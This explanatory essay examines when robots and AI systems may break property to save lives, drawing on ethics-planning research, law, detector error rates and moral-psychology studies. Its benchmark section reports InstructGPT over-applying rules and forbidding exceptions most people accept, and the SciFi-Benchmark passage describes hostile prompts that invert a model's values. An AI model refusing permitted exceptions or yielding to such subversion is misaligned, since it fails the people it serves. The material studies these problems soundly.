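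The experiment considers Hal's life and Carla's life separately instead of adding them together:

| What the planner considers | Hal's plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Both lives, ranked equally | Take the insulin | 0.109 |
| Carla's life first, then Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's life first, then Carla's | Take the insulin | 0 |
| Both lives and a ban on stealing, ranked equally | Take the insulin | 0.237 |
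| Both lives and a rule that allows stealing with compensation | Take the insulin and leave the large sum | 0.147 |

The two scores of zero should not reassure us, because they come from ranking one person's life strictly above the other's. If Hal's life comes first, any chance of saving him justifies any risk to Carla. If Carla's comes first, Hal has to stay at home and die rather than expose her to any risk. Each plan scores zero because its ranking rules out every objection on behalf of the person ranked second.

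The criticism reflected in the score of 0.109 seems to come mainly from the danger to Carla. Kolker and colleagues suggest that the score arises because Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway. But it falls to zero when Carla's life moves to a lower rank, even though Hal is just as likely to die.

Even at equal rank, the ban on stealing does not change Hal's plan in the larger experiment, probably because he usually dies or is arrested before he can steal anything. Adding the ban raises the score by 0.128, which is exactly his chance of surviving two ten-minute periods and avoiding arrest (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8), while waiting means almost certain death. In the two-hour example, by contrast, taking the insulin is certain to break the ban. The ban therefore counts for less when a theft is likely to fail, which is not how most people understand an absolute ban. Someone who wants a ban to hold without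 exception has to rank it first.

The planner can also combine these moral theories with an ordinary goal, such as reaching a destination. The designers then set a budget, which Kolker and colleagues describe as the cost the agent is willing to spend on morality before it reaches the goal. The budget stops a machine from doing good deeds forever instead of finishing its work. It also lets the operator quietly prevent rescues, because a delivery robot with a very small budget would have no time to stop for anyone.

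Each run of the experiment took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. But the number of possible histories can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend their method only for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny. The office door case might be such a problem, since the robot has only a few possible actions and an ambulance is on its way.

### Exceptions in ordinary language

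A large language model can apply rules written in plain English, so an engineer could tell a robot never to damage other people's property unless a life depends on it. A list of such rules is often called a constitution. One earlier system used a handwritten constitution for a language model that controlled a robot, but the people who wrote the rules could not foresee every unsafe situation.

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, have a language model write and revise the rules. In each round, the model lists ethical problems with a rule and rewrites the rule to address them. Given a flat ban on damaging property, it might list the risk that someone could die behind a locked door and add an exception. In the next round, it might list the risk that the robot could act on a false alarm and require the robot to call the owner first.

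In the published example, the procedure removed an exception instead of adding one. The original rule barred a robot from starting violence against humans except in immediate self-defence. By the fifth round, the model had identified self-defence as a loophole and forbidden it wherever a human might come to harm. Nobody can tell in advance whether the procedure will add or remove exceptions to a given rule.

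To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues had the model generate questions from its memory of science fiction, along with possible answers. Three people judged which answers were desirable, and the main results cover the 189 answers on which they all agreed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged the same answers with different constitutions in its prompt. In a second test, the researchers also prompted the model to reverse its understanding of good and bad.

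| Constitution | Agreement with people, normal prompt | Agreement with people, hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws after one round of revision | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 91.5% | 92.3% |

After one round of revision, the Three Laws did better by about nine answers under the normal prompt but worse by about 49 under the hostile one. Sermanet and colleagues think that longer and more specific constitutions generally resist hostile prompts better, because a rule such as "stay inside the fence" requires no judgement about what is good. That does not explain why the Three Laws became less resistant as they grew longer. A revision that improves a rule in ordinary use can therefore make it easier to subvert. This matters for a rescue exception because a burglar might try to persuade a robot that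 someone is dying behind a door.

The 128 rules did well under both prompts, but after ten rounds they were more than 300,000 characters long. Few people could check a text of that length for a badly drafted exception. The questions on which all three people agreed were probably the easier ones. They include whether a computer should launch a nuclear strike on humanity, so agreement on them is weak evidence about how a model would treat a possible emergency in an office. Sermanet and colleagues say experts must review any such constitution before anyone uses it in a robot.

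#### Permissions that change over time

Owners also change their minds about what they allow. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives formal rules for working out what a person currently permits from a series of statements. In its example, Karli tells an assistant not to share her medical records and later says that it may tell her husband which prescriptions she takes. The later, narrower permission becomes an exception to the ban. If she then forbids sharing any of her records, this broader ban cancels the permission. A ban narrower than a permission creates an exception to it, whichever came first.

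A landlord could use the same system to ban robots from his building and then allow them in when someone needs urgent help. But if he repeated the general ban after a burglary, the software would cancel the emergency permission, although he was probably thinking of thieves and would still want a robot to save a dying visitor.

The system also needs a default for owners who have said nothing. The designer can forbid everything the owner has not permitted, or allow everything he has not forbidden. The first default keeps the robot outside while the visitor dies, and the second would let it break the door to deliver a parcel. The necessity exception allows more than the first and less than the second, so the designer would have to add it as a rule that does not come from the owner. On the German view, that rule would also have to apply even when the owner refuses, whereas Olson and colleagues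 let the owner's latest statement cancel an earlier permission.

Olson and colleagues use norms only to block plans the machine has already formed, so even an explicit duty would not make their software start a rescue. If Karli says the assistant must share her records with her children, the software treats sharing them as allowed but not required. A robot built this way could have permission to break the door and still drive past, unless another part of its software gave it the goal of saving lives.

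### What each method needs, and who supplies it

All these methods depend on choices that people make before the robot reaches the door:

| Method | What people must supply | Who sets the ranking or weights |
|---|---|---|
| Badea | Possible actions, values and the effect of each action on each value | The user |
| Yu and Lu | Facts, legal rules and the principle behind each rule | The law, with designers' preferences for cases it leaves open |
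| Bench-Capon | Arguments, their values and which arguments attack which | The audience for the arguments |
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | Formal rules and the probability of every result | Whoever specifies the rules |
| Kolker and colleagues | Possible actions, moral theories and the probability of every result | The people who must approve the system |
| Sermanet and colleagues | Stories or existing rules as a starting point | A language model, subject to human review |
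| Olson and colleagues | The owner's statements in order, and a default | The owner, through the scope and order of the statements |

The other inputs can matter as much as the ranking. Bench-Capon's result for Hal changed when Carla stopped needing insulin, even though the ranking of life and property stayed the same. Egalitarian Hal would take the insulin if the user scored the danger to Carla lower. Two engineers who both put life above property could therefore build robots that behave differently in the same situation.

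Kolker and colleagues would leave the choice of moral theories to "stakeholders", who may include owners, regulators and people the system affects. A care home could ask its residents, but a delivery company cannot ask every landlord on its routes or everyone who might collapse behind a door, so a regulator would have to represent them.

Yu and Lu let designers follow their own preferences only where legal principles do not settle a conflict. German law on autonomous vehicles already gives human life the highest priority, but this sets only a ranking. A weighted system also needs numerical values for the door and the visitor's life, and their ratio determines whether the robot breaks in when the chance of saving him is 1 per cent or waits until it is 50 per cent.

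## Deciding with uncertain sensors and little time

One way to set that ratio is to compare the expected benefit of breaking in with the damage. Let *p* be the probability that someone is in real danger, *g* the amount by which breaking in would raise that person's chance of survival, *V* the value of a life and *D* the cost of the damage. The robot should break in if

*p* × *g* × *V* > *D*

The left-hand side is the expected number of lives saved, converted into money. Dividing both sides by *g* × *V* gives the lowest probability at which the robot should act, *D* ÷ (*g* × *V*). A more expensive door raises this threshold, and a more effective rescue lowers it.

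Governments already use a figure for *V*. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) uses one to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. In the version in force since March 2026, DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. This "value of a statistical life" is the total that many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk that together prevent one death on average. It is not the price of any particular person, and rescuers do not abandon a trapped miner because the search has cost $14.2 million. The figure better suits an engineer, who is writing a rule for people she cannot identify.

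### A thousand alarms for each child

In this example, a security robot patrols car parks in summer and looks for children locked in hot cars. All the numbers are invented except the value of a life. Breaking a window costs $400. A child in danger will certainly die if the robot does nothing and certainly live if it breaks the window, so *g* is 1. The threshold is 400 ÷ 14,200,000, or about 1 in 35,500.

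The robot's detector raises the alarm for 99 per cent of cars containing a child in danger and for 1 per cent of all other cars. One car in 100,000 contains a child in danger. If the robot scans ten million cars, the detector raises the alarm for 99 of the 100 that contain such a child and for about 100,000 of the others. Only one alarm in 1,011 is real, although the detector classifies 99 per cent of cars correctly. Cars without a child in danger are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real ones.

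Under the rule, the robot should still break the window at every alarm, even though about 999 in every 1,000 break-ins are needless. A chance of 1 in 1,011 is about 35 times the threshold. Breaking 1,011 windows costs about $404,000, while the child's life is valued at $14.2 million.

A rescue seldom raises a person's chance of survival from 0 to 100 per cent. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) reports that in the Seattle area, 20 per cent of people survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital if somebody witnesses it, and 4 per cent if nobody does. If breaking a window turned an unwitnessed arrest into a witnessed one, *g* would be at most about 0.16, and the threshold would rise to about 1 in 5,700. Even 0.16 is probably too high, because the two groups of patients may differ in other ways.

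The gain also depends on what happens once the door is open. Suppose the office door costs $2,000. If breaking it raised the visitor's chance of survival by 16 percentage points, the threshold would be about 1 in 1,100. But a delivery robot that cannot resuscitate anyone may only save the ambulance crew a few seconds at the entrance. If that added one percentage point, the threshold would be about 1 in 70. The robot might still meet it, because a shape on the floor that did not react to the horn is much better evidence than a single alarm from a scanner in a car park.

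### What the sum leaves out

A needless break-in can cause fear, lost privacy and inconvenience as well as broken glass. If those harms are valued at about $13,700 per needless break-in, the benefit in the car-park example disappears. A broken car window is unlikely to be that upsetting, but a machine forcing its way into a bedroom at night might be, particularly if it carries cameras. Kolker and colleagues object to measuring everything on one scale in this way. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which they say does not match intuition.

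Break-ins can also hurt people. Glass could fall on a sleeping baby, or a frightened homeowner could shoot at the intruder and hit a neighbour. There are 1,010 needless break-ins for every child saved, so if one in 1,010 killed somebody, the policy would save no lives on balance.

The total also doesn't show who bears the cost. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, a commuter whose car the robot scans on 200 days a year can expect to lose two windows a year. Each scan costs her $4 on average and produces about $141 of expected benefit, but if she has no children, that benefit goes to other people. A fund could pay for the windows, but she would still have to keep taking the car to be repaired.

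A fleet that scans a million cars a day would break about 10,000 windows to reach ten children. If all the robots run the same software, their errors will cluster, perhaps on one model of car or one brand of doll. Apple's crash detection had a fault of this kind, with false alarms at ski resorts and on roller coasters, according to heise online's *Google Pixel Watch 3 detects cardiac arrest and alerts rescuers*.

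Shared errors make a second detector useless as a check on the first, though they do not change the average number of needless break-ins. If the second detector has the same error rates but errs independently, about one in 11 cars that set off both will contain a child in danger. If it is a copy of the first and sees the same scene, the figure stays at about one in 1,000.

### Checking before breaking

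Before breaking the window or driving on, the robot can knock, shine a light inside or send a picture to a person. If a check always reveals whether a child is in danger, then over 1,011 alarms checking saves 1,010 windows, worth $404,000, which is about 2.8 per cent of $14.2 million. Checking is therefore worthwhile if the delay raises the one endangered child's risk of death by less than about 2.8 percentage points. In symbols, the added risk must be less than *D* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × *V*).

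The time this allows for checking depends on the danger. Shah and Sunshine write that a person's chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7 to 10 per cent for every minute without resuscitation. If these are percentage points, the check may take only 17 to 24 seconds. If they are percentages of a chance that starts at 20 per cent, it may take about one and a half to two minutes. Heat usually kills more slowly. *Child Presence Detection Algorithm in School Buses Based on Infrared Array* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a closed 19-seat bus, where the air could approach 40 °C within 20 minutes when it was 30 °C outside. Spending half a minute checking through the window matters little soon after the doors close, but much more if the child has already been inside for an hour.

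The robot may also take longer to decide when a needless break-in costs more. If each one costs $2,400, because it frightens somebody as well as breaking the glass, the permitted increase in risk rises from 2.8 to about 17 percentage points.

Real checks make mistakes, and dismissing an emergency does serious harm. If the robot looks through the window and misses three of every 100 children in danger, the harm from those misses alone outweighs the value of all the windows the check saves. The robot should therefore treat different results differently. A clear reply from someone inside is a good reason to wait, but seeing no child is a poor one, because a child could be under a blanket.

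Google's Pixel Watch 3 uses a check of this kind before it phones for help. When its sensors suggest that the wearer has no pulse, the watch vibrates and shows a message, then adds a sound if the wearer doesn't respond. It tries to call the emergency services only after 35 seconds without a response. The wearer can stop this process by tapping a button or moving an arm purposefully. In one study, the check appeared 16 times, and responsive users cleared it 15 times.

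If a check removed the same share of false alarms in the car park and never dismissed a real case, about one in 64 of the remaining alarms would be real, instead of one in 1,011. But the watch can treat silence as a warning because a healthy wearer can nearly always respond, whereas a child strapped into a car seat cannot press a button and may be too young to answer.

### How often real detectors are wrong

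The invented detector's accuracy is close to the best that researchers report. *RapidPD* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) detects people and pets in a parked car from the way breathing and other small movements disturb a Wi-Fi signal. The test subjects included an infant, six children, adults, a dog and a cat. The system recognised 99.32 per cent of cases in which a person or animal was present and gave a false alarm in 1.64 per cent of cases in which the car was empty.

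At those rates, with one child in danger per 100,000 cars, about one alarm in 1,650 would be real, even if every child the system found was in danger. In practice the share would be smaller, because the system detects only that something alive is present, so a cat or a father asleep in the driver's seat with the air conditioning on would also set it off.

Faster detection can also mean more false alarms. Guo and colleagues say that earlier Wi-Fi systems needed 20 seconds to a minute of data to detect a sleeping child or other living thing, whereas Euro NCAP, the European car-safety testing programme, requires a response within ten seconds. Their own system uses one second of data at a time. But if it gave an answer every second, an error rate of 1.64 per cent would produce about one false alarm a minute in an empty car. A robot should therefore wait for several consistent readings before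 it breaks a window.

Liu and colleagues' school-bus system measures heat instead of movement, which helps it detect sleeping children. It takes a reading at each degree as the bus warms from 26 to 33 °C, and reports a child if at least four of the eight readings are positive. In 40 trials in which a child chose where to sit or lie, it detected the child in 37. It missed children hidden behind a seat back. It also becomes less reliable as the bus approaches body temperature, and above 37 °C it cannot work at all. The system therefore cannot detect a child when the danger is greatest, so a robot using it would have to rely on earlier readings. All 40 trials had a child on board, so they do not measure how often the system would raise the alarm for an empty bus.

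Tests outside the laboratory give much lower figures. In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) used ceiling cameras to film seven residents of a Japanese care facility for people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. In 6,272 hours of recordings, two reviewers who did not know the software's results counted 74 falls. The software had detected 39. After an update, it detected 23 of 34. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* reviews studies in which wearable detectors reached 95 to 100 per cent, but on simulated falls, mostly by healthy volunteers.

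| System | Test | Real cases detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, Wi-Fi in a car | People and pets placed in a parked car | 99.3% | 1.64% of tests with an empty car |
| Liu and colleagues, heat sensors in a bus | One child in each of 40 trials | 92.5% | Not measured in these trials |
| Kamo and colleagues, ceiling cameras | 74 real falls | 52.7%, or 67.6% after an update | 55% of alarms, or 58% after the update |
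| Pixel Watch 3 | Blood flow to the wrist cut off, and everyday wear | 67.2% | One unintended call per 21.67 years of wear |

The figures for the watch come from *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch*. At a rate of one unintended call per wearer in more than 21 years, a million wearers would make about 46,000 such calls a year. The Björn Steiger Foundation, a German emergency-care charity, has warned that false calls from smartwatch fall detection tie up rescuers whom other people need, according to Heise online.

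Kamo and colleagues' cameras missed many more cases than the invented detector, yet 45 per cent of their alarms were real, compared with one in 1,000 in the car park. This is mainly because the residents had all fallen in the previous year and often fell again, whereas children in mortal danger are extremely rare in parked cars. A robot in a care home can therefore act on an alarm that should only make a robot in a car park look again.

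Staff at the care facility reported only 21 of the 74 falls, but every fall they reported was real. The cameras found more falls but also raised about one false alarm every 133 hours. This trade-off is worthwhile if a nurse responds by opening the door to look, but not if a machine responds by breaking it down. *AI in Long-Term Care* argues that even an accurate fall detector is reliable only if the people around it act on its signal promptly and accountably.

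### Florida's law on hot cars

Legislators have already set conditions for people who break car windows. More than 849 children have died in hot vehicles in the United States since 1998, by Liu and colleagues' count. Florida passed its law in 2016, and it protects a rescuer from having to pay for damage to the vehicle. The State of Florida's *Rescue of vulnerable person or domestic animal from a motor vehicle* (2025) lists five conditions in this order:

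1. The rescuer determines that the vehicle is locked or that the person or animal has no other reasonable way to get out without help.
2. The rescuer believes, in good faith and reasonably, that entry is necessary because the person or animal is in imminent danger of harm.
3. The rescuer makes sure that somebody notifies the police or calls 911 before the entry or immediately afterwards.
4. The rescuer uses no more force than necessary.
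5. The rescuer stays with the person or animal in a safe place near the vehicle until the police or another first responder arrives.

A robot could meet most of these conditions, since it can try the door handle, place a call, strike one window and wait. The difficult condition is reasonable belief in danger, because it depends on the quality of the robot's evidence. The law is also written for a rescuer who intends to take the child out, so a robot that can break glass but cannot lift a toddler would need somebody nearby to help. The immunity covers "a person" who enters, and the Act does not specify whether that includes a company that sends a robot.

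Florida law does not require the rescuer to look for the car's owner, and it lets the rescuer call emergency services after entering. Both rules save time, and they suit a car because the rescuer can usually see inside and the damage is small. At the office building, the robot sees less and would do more damage, so a duty to phone first is easier to defend.

The same five conditions apply to a child and to a dog, although the simple sum implies they should not. If a dog's life counted for $10,000, breaking a $400 window would require at least a 4 per cent chance of saving the dog, about 1,400 times the threshold for a child. A judge could allow for this by requiring stronger evidence before calling a belief about a dog reasonable. A robot with Guo and colleagues' detector could not make the distinction, because the detector reports only that someone or something is in the car.

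### When police may enter a home

American police usually need a warrant to enter a home. In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the Supreme Court allowed officers to enter without one to give emergency aid if they have an "objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be. Lower courts disagreed about whether this meant probable cause, the standard for most criminal searches. On 14 January 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Case v. Montana* that it does not.

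William Case told his former girlfriend by phone that he was going to kill himself. She then heard a click, a pop and silence. The police knocked, shouted through an open window and shone torches inside, where they saw an empty holster and what looked like a suicide note. They went in about 40 minutes after arriving. Case threw open the curtain of a bedroom closet while holding a dark object, and an officer who thought it was a gun shot him in the abdomen. He survived, and a jury convicted him of assaulting an officer.

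The court declined to require probable cause because that standard grew out of criminal investigation and fits emergencies badly. It also rejected the Montana courts' weaker test, which required only specific facts that would lead an officer to suspect someone was in peril. What the officers had heard and seen was enough, because Case might already have been bleeding or might have shot himself if they had left. Case argued that the main danger was that the entry would provoke a shoot-out, and that the officers' long wait showed they knew this. The court accepted that the risk of a confrontation explained part of the delay, but held that going in to stop him from killing himself was still reasonable.

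#### How certain must a rescuer be?

The court gave no minimum probability, but hardly anyone would say they believe something they think has a one in 1,000 chance of being true. An alarm from the car park would therefore almost certainly fail the test by itself. The legal standard is far stricter than the sum. Even if the standard required only a 10 per cent chance that someone would die without help, and entry was certain to save them, the sum would justify that threshold only if a needless entry cost about $1.6 million.

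Privacy alone is unlikely to be worth that much. The danger of police entries explains more of the gap. In a separate opinion, Justice Sonia Sotomayor cited a report that officers shot and killed the person they had been called to help in 178 cases over two years. She noted signs that Case was uninjured and waiting for the officers to come in and shoot him, but she agreed that the evidence of a gunshot outweighed them. In other cases, she wrote, officers might do better to talk from a distance, phone the person, or bring in relatives or mental-health workers.

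A lenient standard would also let officers use weak signs of trouble as a pretext for entering homes. An unarmed robot that opens a car poses less of either danger, which is a reason to let it act on weaker evidence than police need to enter a home. But this doesn't justify a threshold as low as 1 in 35,500, because the calculation behind that figure leaves out the commuter's windows, shared errors and the chance to check.

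The constitutional rule restrains the government, so it would apply to a police robot but not to a private delivery company. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that the police exception reflects an older privilege that allows any private person to enter another's property to avert serious physical harm, and that officers generally have the same privilege as everyone else.

### Reasonable mistakes

Gorsuch also explained that, under the older privilege, courts have long asked whether the person judged the situation adequately at the time, not whether the danger later proved real. The Restatement likewise protects a passer-by who reasonably mistakes a sleeping cleaner for a dying visitor.

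A more serious intrusion leaves less room for error. Gorsuch discussed *King v. Coate*, a 1772 English case in which the defendant had confined a person in a madhouse for two months. Lord Mansfield said that a plea of necessity must "stand the strictest test". Gorsuch was not surprised that the law required much more to justify taking away someone's liberty than to justify entering property to protect human safety.

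A person may be allowed to act on a mistaken belief and still have to pay for the damage. Under the Restatement, the passer-by must still pay the landlord for the door. In Florida, a rescuer who reasonably believes that a child is in danger does not have to pay for damage to the car, even if the child seat turns out to hold a doll. Section 904 of the German Civil Code is stricter than either because it does not cover imagined dangers.

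It is harder to say what would count as a reasonable mistake by a robot. The operator has to justify both relying on the detector and acting on the particular reading, given everything else the robot could observe. Relying on a detector that works well in a laboratory may be unreasonable in a car park. Even with a good detector, acting on the reading is unreasonable if the robot ignores a woman waving through the windscreen.

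An operator whose robot breaks 1,000 windows to save one child faces a further difficulty, because the robot did not act on a false belief, as a mistaken human rescuer does. It correctly estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a child each time and broke the window anyway. The operator could argue that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is itself a danger. That argument is convincing when a child is plainly locked in a hot car and might survive until her parents return, but much less so when the doubt is whether there is a child at all, since an empty car puts nobody in danger. Laws that require a reasonable belief in danger therefore seem to rule out most of the break-ins that the calculation would support.

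Judging the decision by what the robot could have known also guards against hindsight bias. Otherwise, the operator would seem at fault whenever the robot forced a door on a false alarm or left one closed and someone died behind it. The hypothetical retrospection that Kolker and colleagues adapted for machines follows the same principle.

### Staged emergencies

A robot that acts on slight evidence is easy to deceive. A thief who wanted a door open would only have to make an emergency look possible, and the owner would lose whatever was behind it rather than a $400 window. If each staged emergency cost a shopkeeper $100,000 in stolen goods, the policy would still break even by the simple sum with 142 burglaries for every life saved, but few shopkeepers would agree to it.

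A violent partner, like a thief, could lie to a robot to get through a locked door. The partner might say that a woman has collapsed inside when she has actually locked the door to protect herself, and opening it would remove that protection. The robot should give less weight to a report from a person who wants to get in than to what it can observe for itself.

Knocking and waiting for a reply removes honest errors, such as mistaking a sleeping cleaner for a casualty, but does little against someone staging an emergency, who will stay silent. Evidence from an independent source is more useful, such as a caretaker on the phone, the building's own cameras or a trained person watching the robot's video. A human reviewer may notice that a scene looks arranged, though people can be fooled too.

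Some of Florida's conditions also deter fraud. A burglar would gain little by faking an emergency if the robot calls the emergency services and stays at the door until they arrive. These steps add almost no risk for an endangered person if the robot calls while it prepares to break in. Requiring proof that the emergency is genuine would add far more risk, because an unconscious person cannot provide any.

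### After the door is open

The permission to enter covers only what the emergency requires. Gorsuch pointed to section 214 of the Restatement, under which a rescuer may not enter in a way that a reasonable person would consider unnecessary. The robot should try the handle first and, if it must break a window, choose a pane away from the person inside. If the aisle is clear, it should not drive through a display of glassware. It should stop as soon as it finds that nobody needs help.

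The limit applies to looking around as well as to breaking things. The U.S. Supreme Court said that officers who enter to give aid may not search beyond what is reasonably needed to deal with the emergency and keep themselves safe. A robot's cameras may record every letter on a desk as it crosses the room. Its operator should not use these pictures to improve the robot's maps or pass on whatever else they show.

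Somebody then has to tell the owner and protect the property. Florida law requires a call to the police but not to the car's owner, and its final condition protects the rescued person rather than the vehicle. These gaps matter more for a building, because after a false alarm the landlord may not know that his entrance is open, and a thief could do more harm in the next hour than the robot did. The robot should tell him when and why it opened the door and give him the operator's name, then stay there until someone can close it. If the robot has to leave for another emergency, the operator should send a guard or a locksmith.

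The robot should record its sensor readings, the probability its software calculated, the software version, the calls it made and the time of each step, so that people can judge its decision fairly. Without the readings, nobody can tell whether a mistaken break-in was reasonable. With records from many cases, the operator could also work out how often the alarms were real and correct its initial guess of one in 100,000. The records must include alarms on which the robot did nothing, or the operator will never learn how many people the robot failed to help.

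Keeping a record of the robot's entry conflicts with the owner's privacy. Video of a bedroom is good evidence of why the robot came in, but an occupant may want it destroyed. The operator could keep the few seconds that led to the decision, blur everything else and show the result to the landlord and the occupant. It should delete the footage once any claim is settled, but keep the error counts.

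## What people and AI models judge in such cases

Landlords and jurors will judge a robot's break-in partly by their own sense of when breaking a rule is justified. Psychologists have studied that sense with invented stories about property. The best known is the Heinz dilemma, which the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg made famous. Heinz's wife is dying of cancer, and only one drug might save her. The druggist charges ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, and the druggist will neither lower it nor let him pay the rest later. People are asked whether Heinz should steal the drug. Because the druggist has refused, the story is closer to Thomson's variant, in which the drug's owner says no over the phone, than to the empty cabin.

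### Why Kohlberg scored reasons

Kohlberg wanted to find out how moral reasoning develops as people grow up, so he classified the reasons they gave for an answer rather than the answer itself. His scale has six stages in three levels. People at the lowest level reason from punishment and self-interest, at the middle level from rules and other people's expectations, and at the highest level from abstract principles. Each level can support either answer:

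| Stages | Heinz should steal the drug | Heinz should not steal it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | He would be lonely without his wife | He would go to prison |
| 3–4 | A good husband looks after his wife | Theft is against the law |
| 5–6 | The right to life comes before property | Nobody may use another person's things as a mere means |

A high score therefore does not show whether someone accepts the necessity exception. The judges in *Southwark*, who feared disorder if homelessness excused trespass, would probably score at stage 4. A Kantian who rejected the exception because of a universal principle would score higher while reaching much the same verdict.

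### A stranger's offer

In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) asked people for moral judgements about property damage. In their main story, a rich stranger asks a man called Hank to do something to his neighbour's property. The stranger offers between $100 and $1 million or, in one version, threatens to kill Hank's son if he refuses. The 360 participants, 60 for each version, judged whether each of ten kinds of damage would be morally acceptable, from painting the neighbour's mailbox blue to demolishing his house. Another 100 people named the smallest payment for which they would let the stranger do the same things to their own property.

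Participants accepted the damage more often when the offer was larger and less often when the damage was worse. But when only money was at stake, it was rare for more than half of them to accept a given kind of damage. In the paid versions, about 60 per cent apparently rejected all ten kinds.

When the son was in danger, however, the "vast majority" accepted the damage. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) gives exact figures for two of the cases. To save the son, 52 of 60 people would let Hank paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter. Only two of 60 would let him break all the neighbour's windows for $100.

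People were randomly assigned to read one version, so the groups should be similar. If so, at least 46 per cent of people would refuse every kind of damage for the money offered but would paint over the mural to save the boy. Most of those who appear to follow the rules strictly when Hank stands to gain would therefore make an exception to save a life.

This pattern fits any view on which a threat to life can outweigh or limit a property right. It fits less well with the view that the breach is always wrong, but participants said only whether Hank's act was "acceptable", and some may have meant that they could not blame him. A father facing a killer has a very strong excuse. Lawyers would usually call his defence duress, because another person is making the threat. The experiment does not show that people would accept the same damage from someone or something without that excuse, such as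 a calm passer-by or a robot.

#### What Hank owes

Participants also said how much Hank should pay the neighbour if he took the stranger's money. Many chose an even split. Others chose a smaller sum that rose with the damage, at least when the offer was large enough to cover it. When the offer was too small to cover the damage, many said Hank should give the neighbour all the money.

Feinberg would expect payment for the damage. Half a million dollars for a blue mailbox far exceeds the damage and looks more like a share of the profit. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that people imagine a bargain between the two neighbours. However, the payment figures include answers from people who thought Hank should have refused, and some of them may have meant the money as damages for a wrong rather than the price of a permissible act.

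Levine and colleagues left the threat to the son out of this analysis because there was no offer to compare the payments with. The results are therefore irrelevant to Feinberg's dispute with Christie over payment.

#### Charity and the unreasonable neighbour

A second experiment tested whether people simply want the most good done. Hank can earn $1 million by painting the house of Steve, a stranger whom he picks from the phone book and cannot reach. He has also read about Carol, whose house somebody painted by mistake. The 163 participants who passed the comprehension checks chose the most acceptable course:

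| Choice | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Accept and pay Steve only | 42.3% |
| Refuse | 41.7% |
| Accept and pay both | 10.4% |
| Accept and keep everything | 3.7% |
| Accept and give the money to charity | 1.8% |
| Accept and pay Carol only | 0% |

An act consequentialist should normally prefer the charity, which three people chose. A rule consequentialist can explain the result better, since a rule of compensating the owner of the damaged house makes all owners more secure. The result also fits the view that Hank owes Steve something because he acted against Steve's right but did nothing to Carol.

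In a third experiment, some participants learned that the neighbour was reasonable and would probably agree to a blue house, especially if it left him better off. Others learned that he was very unreasonable and would probably refuse even then. A first round with 145 usable answers was inconclusive, but a second with 582 showed clearly that people chose to accept the money and share it more often when the neighbour was reasonable. So they gave some weight to what this particular owner would say, not only to what a sensible owner would say.

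Hank loses a windfall if he respects an unreasonable refusal, whereas the backpacker would lose his life. Levine and colleagues did not test a case that combined the unreasonable neighbour with the threat to the son, so their experiment does not show how many people share Thomson's view that one may take a stubborn owner's toothpick.

They also warn that people can rig an imagined bargain in their own favour. Hank might persuade himself that his neighbour already wanted to dig up the lawn. A delivery company faces a similar temptation when it has to guess whether landlords would consent to broken doors.

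### Judging a robot by its own standard

*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) studied robots and people as advisers in a dilemma about sacrificing one person for the common good. Participants thought better of a robot when its advice followed the norms they would apply to the robot's own actions, regardless of what they expected of the person it advised. Human advisers also seemed to make a better impression when they recommended the action that served the common good, although people blamed a human less for refraining from the sacrifice herself.

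This suggests that people may hold a robot to a separate standard even when a human carries out the act. But the dilemma sets one life against others, and many people who would break a door to save someone would not sacrifice another person to do it. An experiment on whether people judge a robot more harshly than a passer-by would have to keep the door, the damage and the visitor the same and change only who breaks in. It should also include a false alarm, since people might forgive a passer-by who mistook a sleeping cleaner for a dying visitor but not a company whose software made the same mistake.

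### The first tests of language models

Jin and colleagues turned Hank's story and two others into MoralExceptQA, a test for language models. It has 148 short cases about jumping a queue, damaging a neighbour's property, and "cannonballing" into a pool at a summer camp that forbids it. A model passes a case if it gives the same answer as most people in the underlying study.

The people favoured breaking the rule in only 11 of the 54 property cases, so a program that always answers "no" scores well on them. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine how often a model's answers are correct with how many of the "yes" and "no" cases it identifies.

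| Method | Property cases | Queue cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 70.6 | 33.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6.9 | 35.0 |
| GPT-3 | 72.6 | 36.5 |
| InstructGPT | 70.0 | 42.4 |
| InstructGPT with guiding questions | 70.7 | 62.1 |

The guiding questions covered the purpose of the rule, whether breaking it would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. They helped a great deal in cases about queues but hardly at all in cases about property.

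A model could also match nearly all the best property scores despite an important failure, never letting Hank save his son's life. Paid offers rarely won a majority, so most of the 11 exceptions were probably cases in which his son would otherwise die.

Without the guiding questions, InstructGPT tended to apply the rule strictly. More than 98 per cent of its errors came from forbidding something that most people allowed. When Jin and colleagues asked it to explain its answers, it quoted the rule in 79 per cent of cases without mentioning the unusual circumstances. It was also poor at estimating how much money people would want for damage to things such as a child's mural. These models are now several generations old, so these early results don't show what machines can do today.

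### Newer models and imagined bargains

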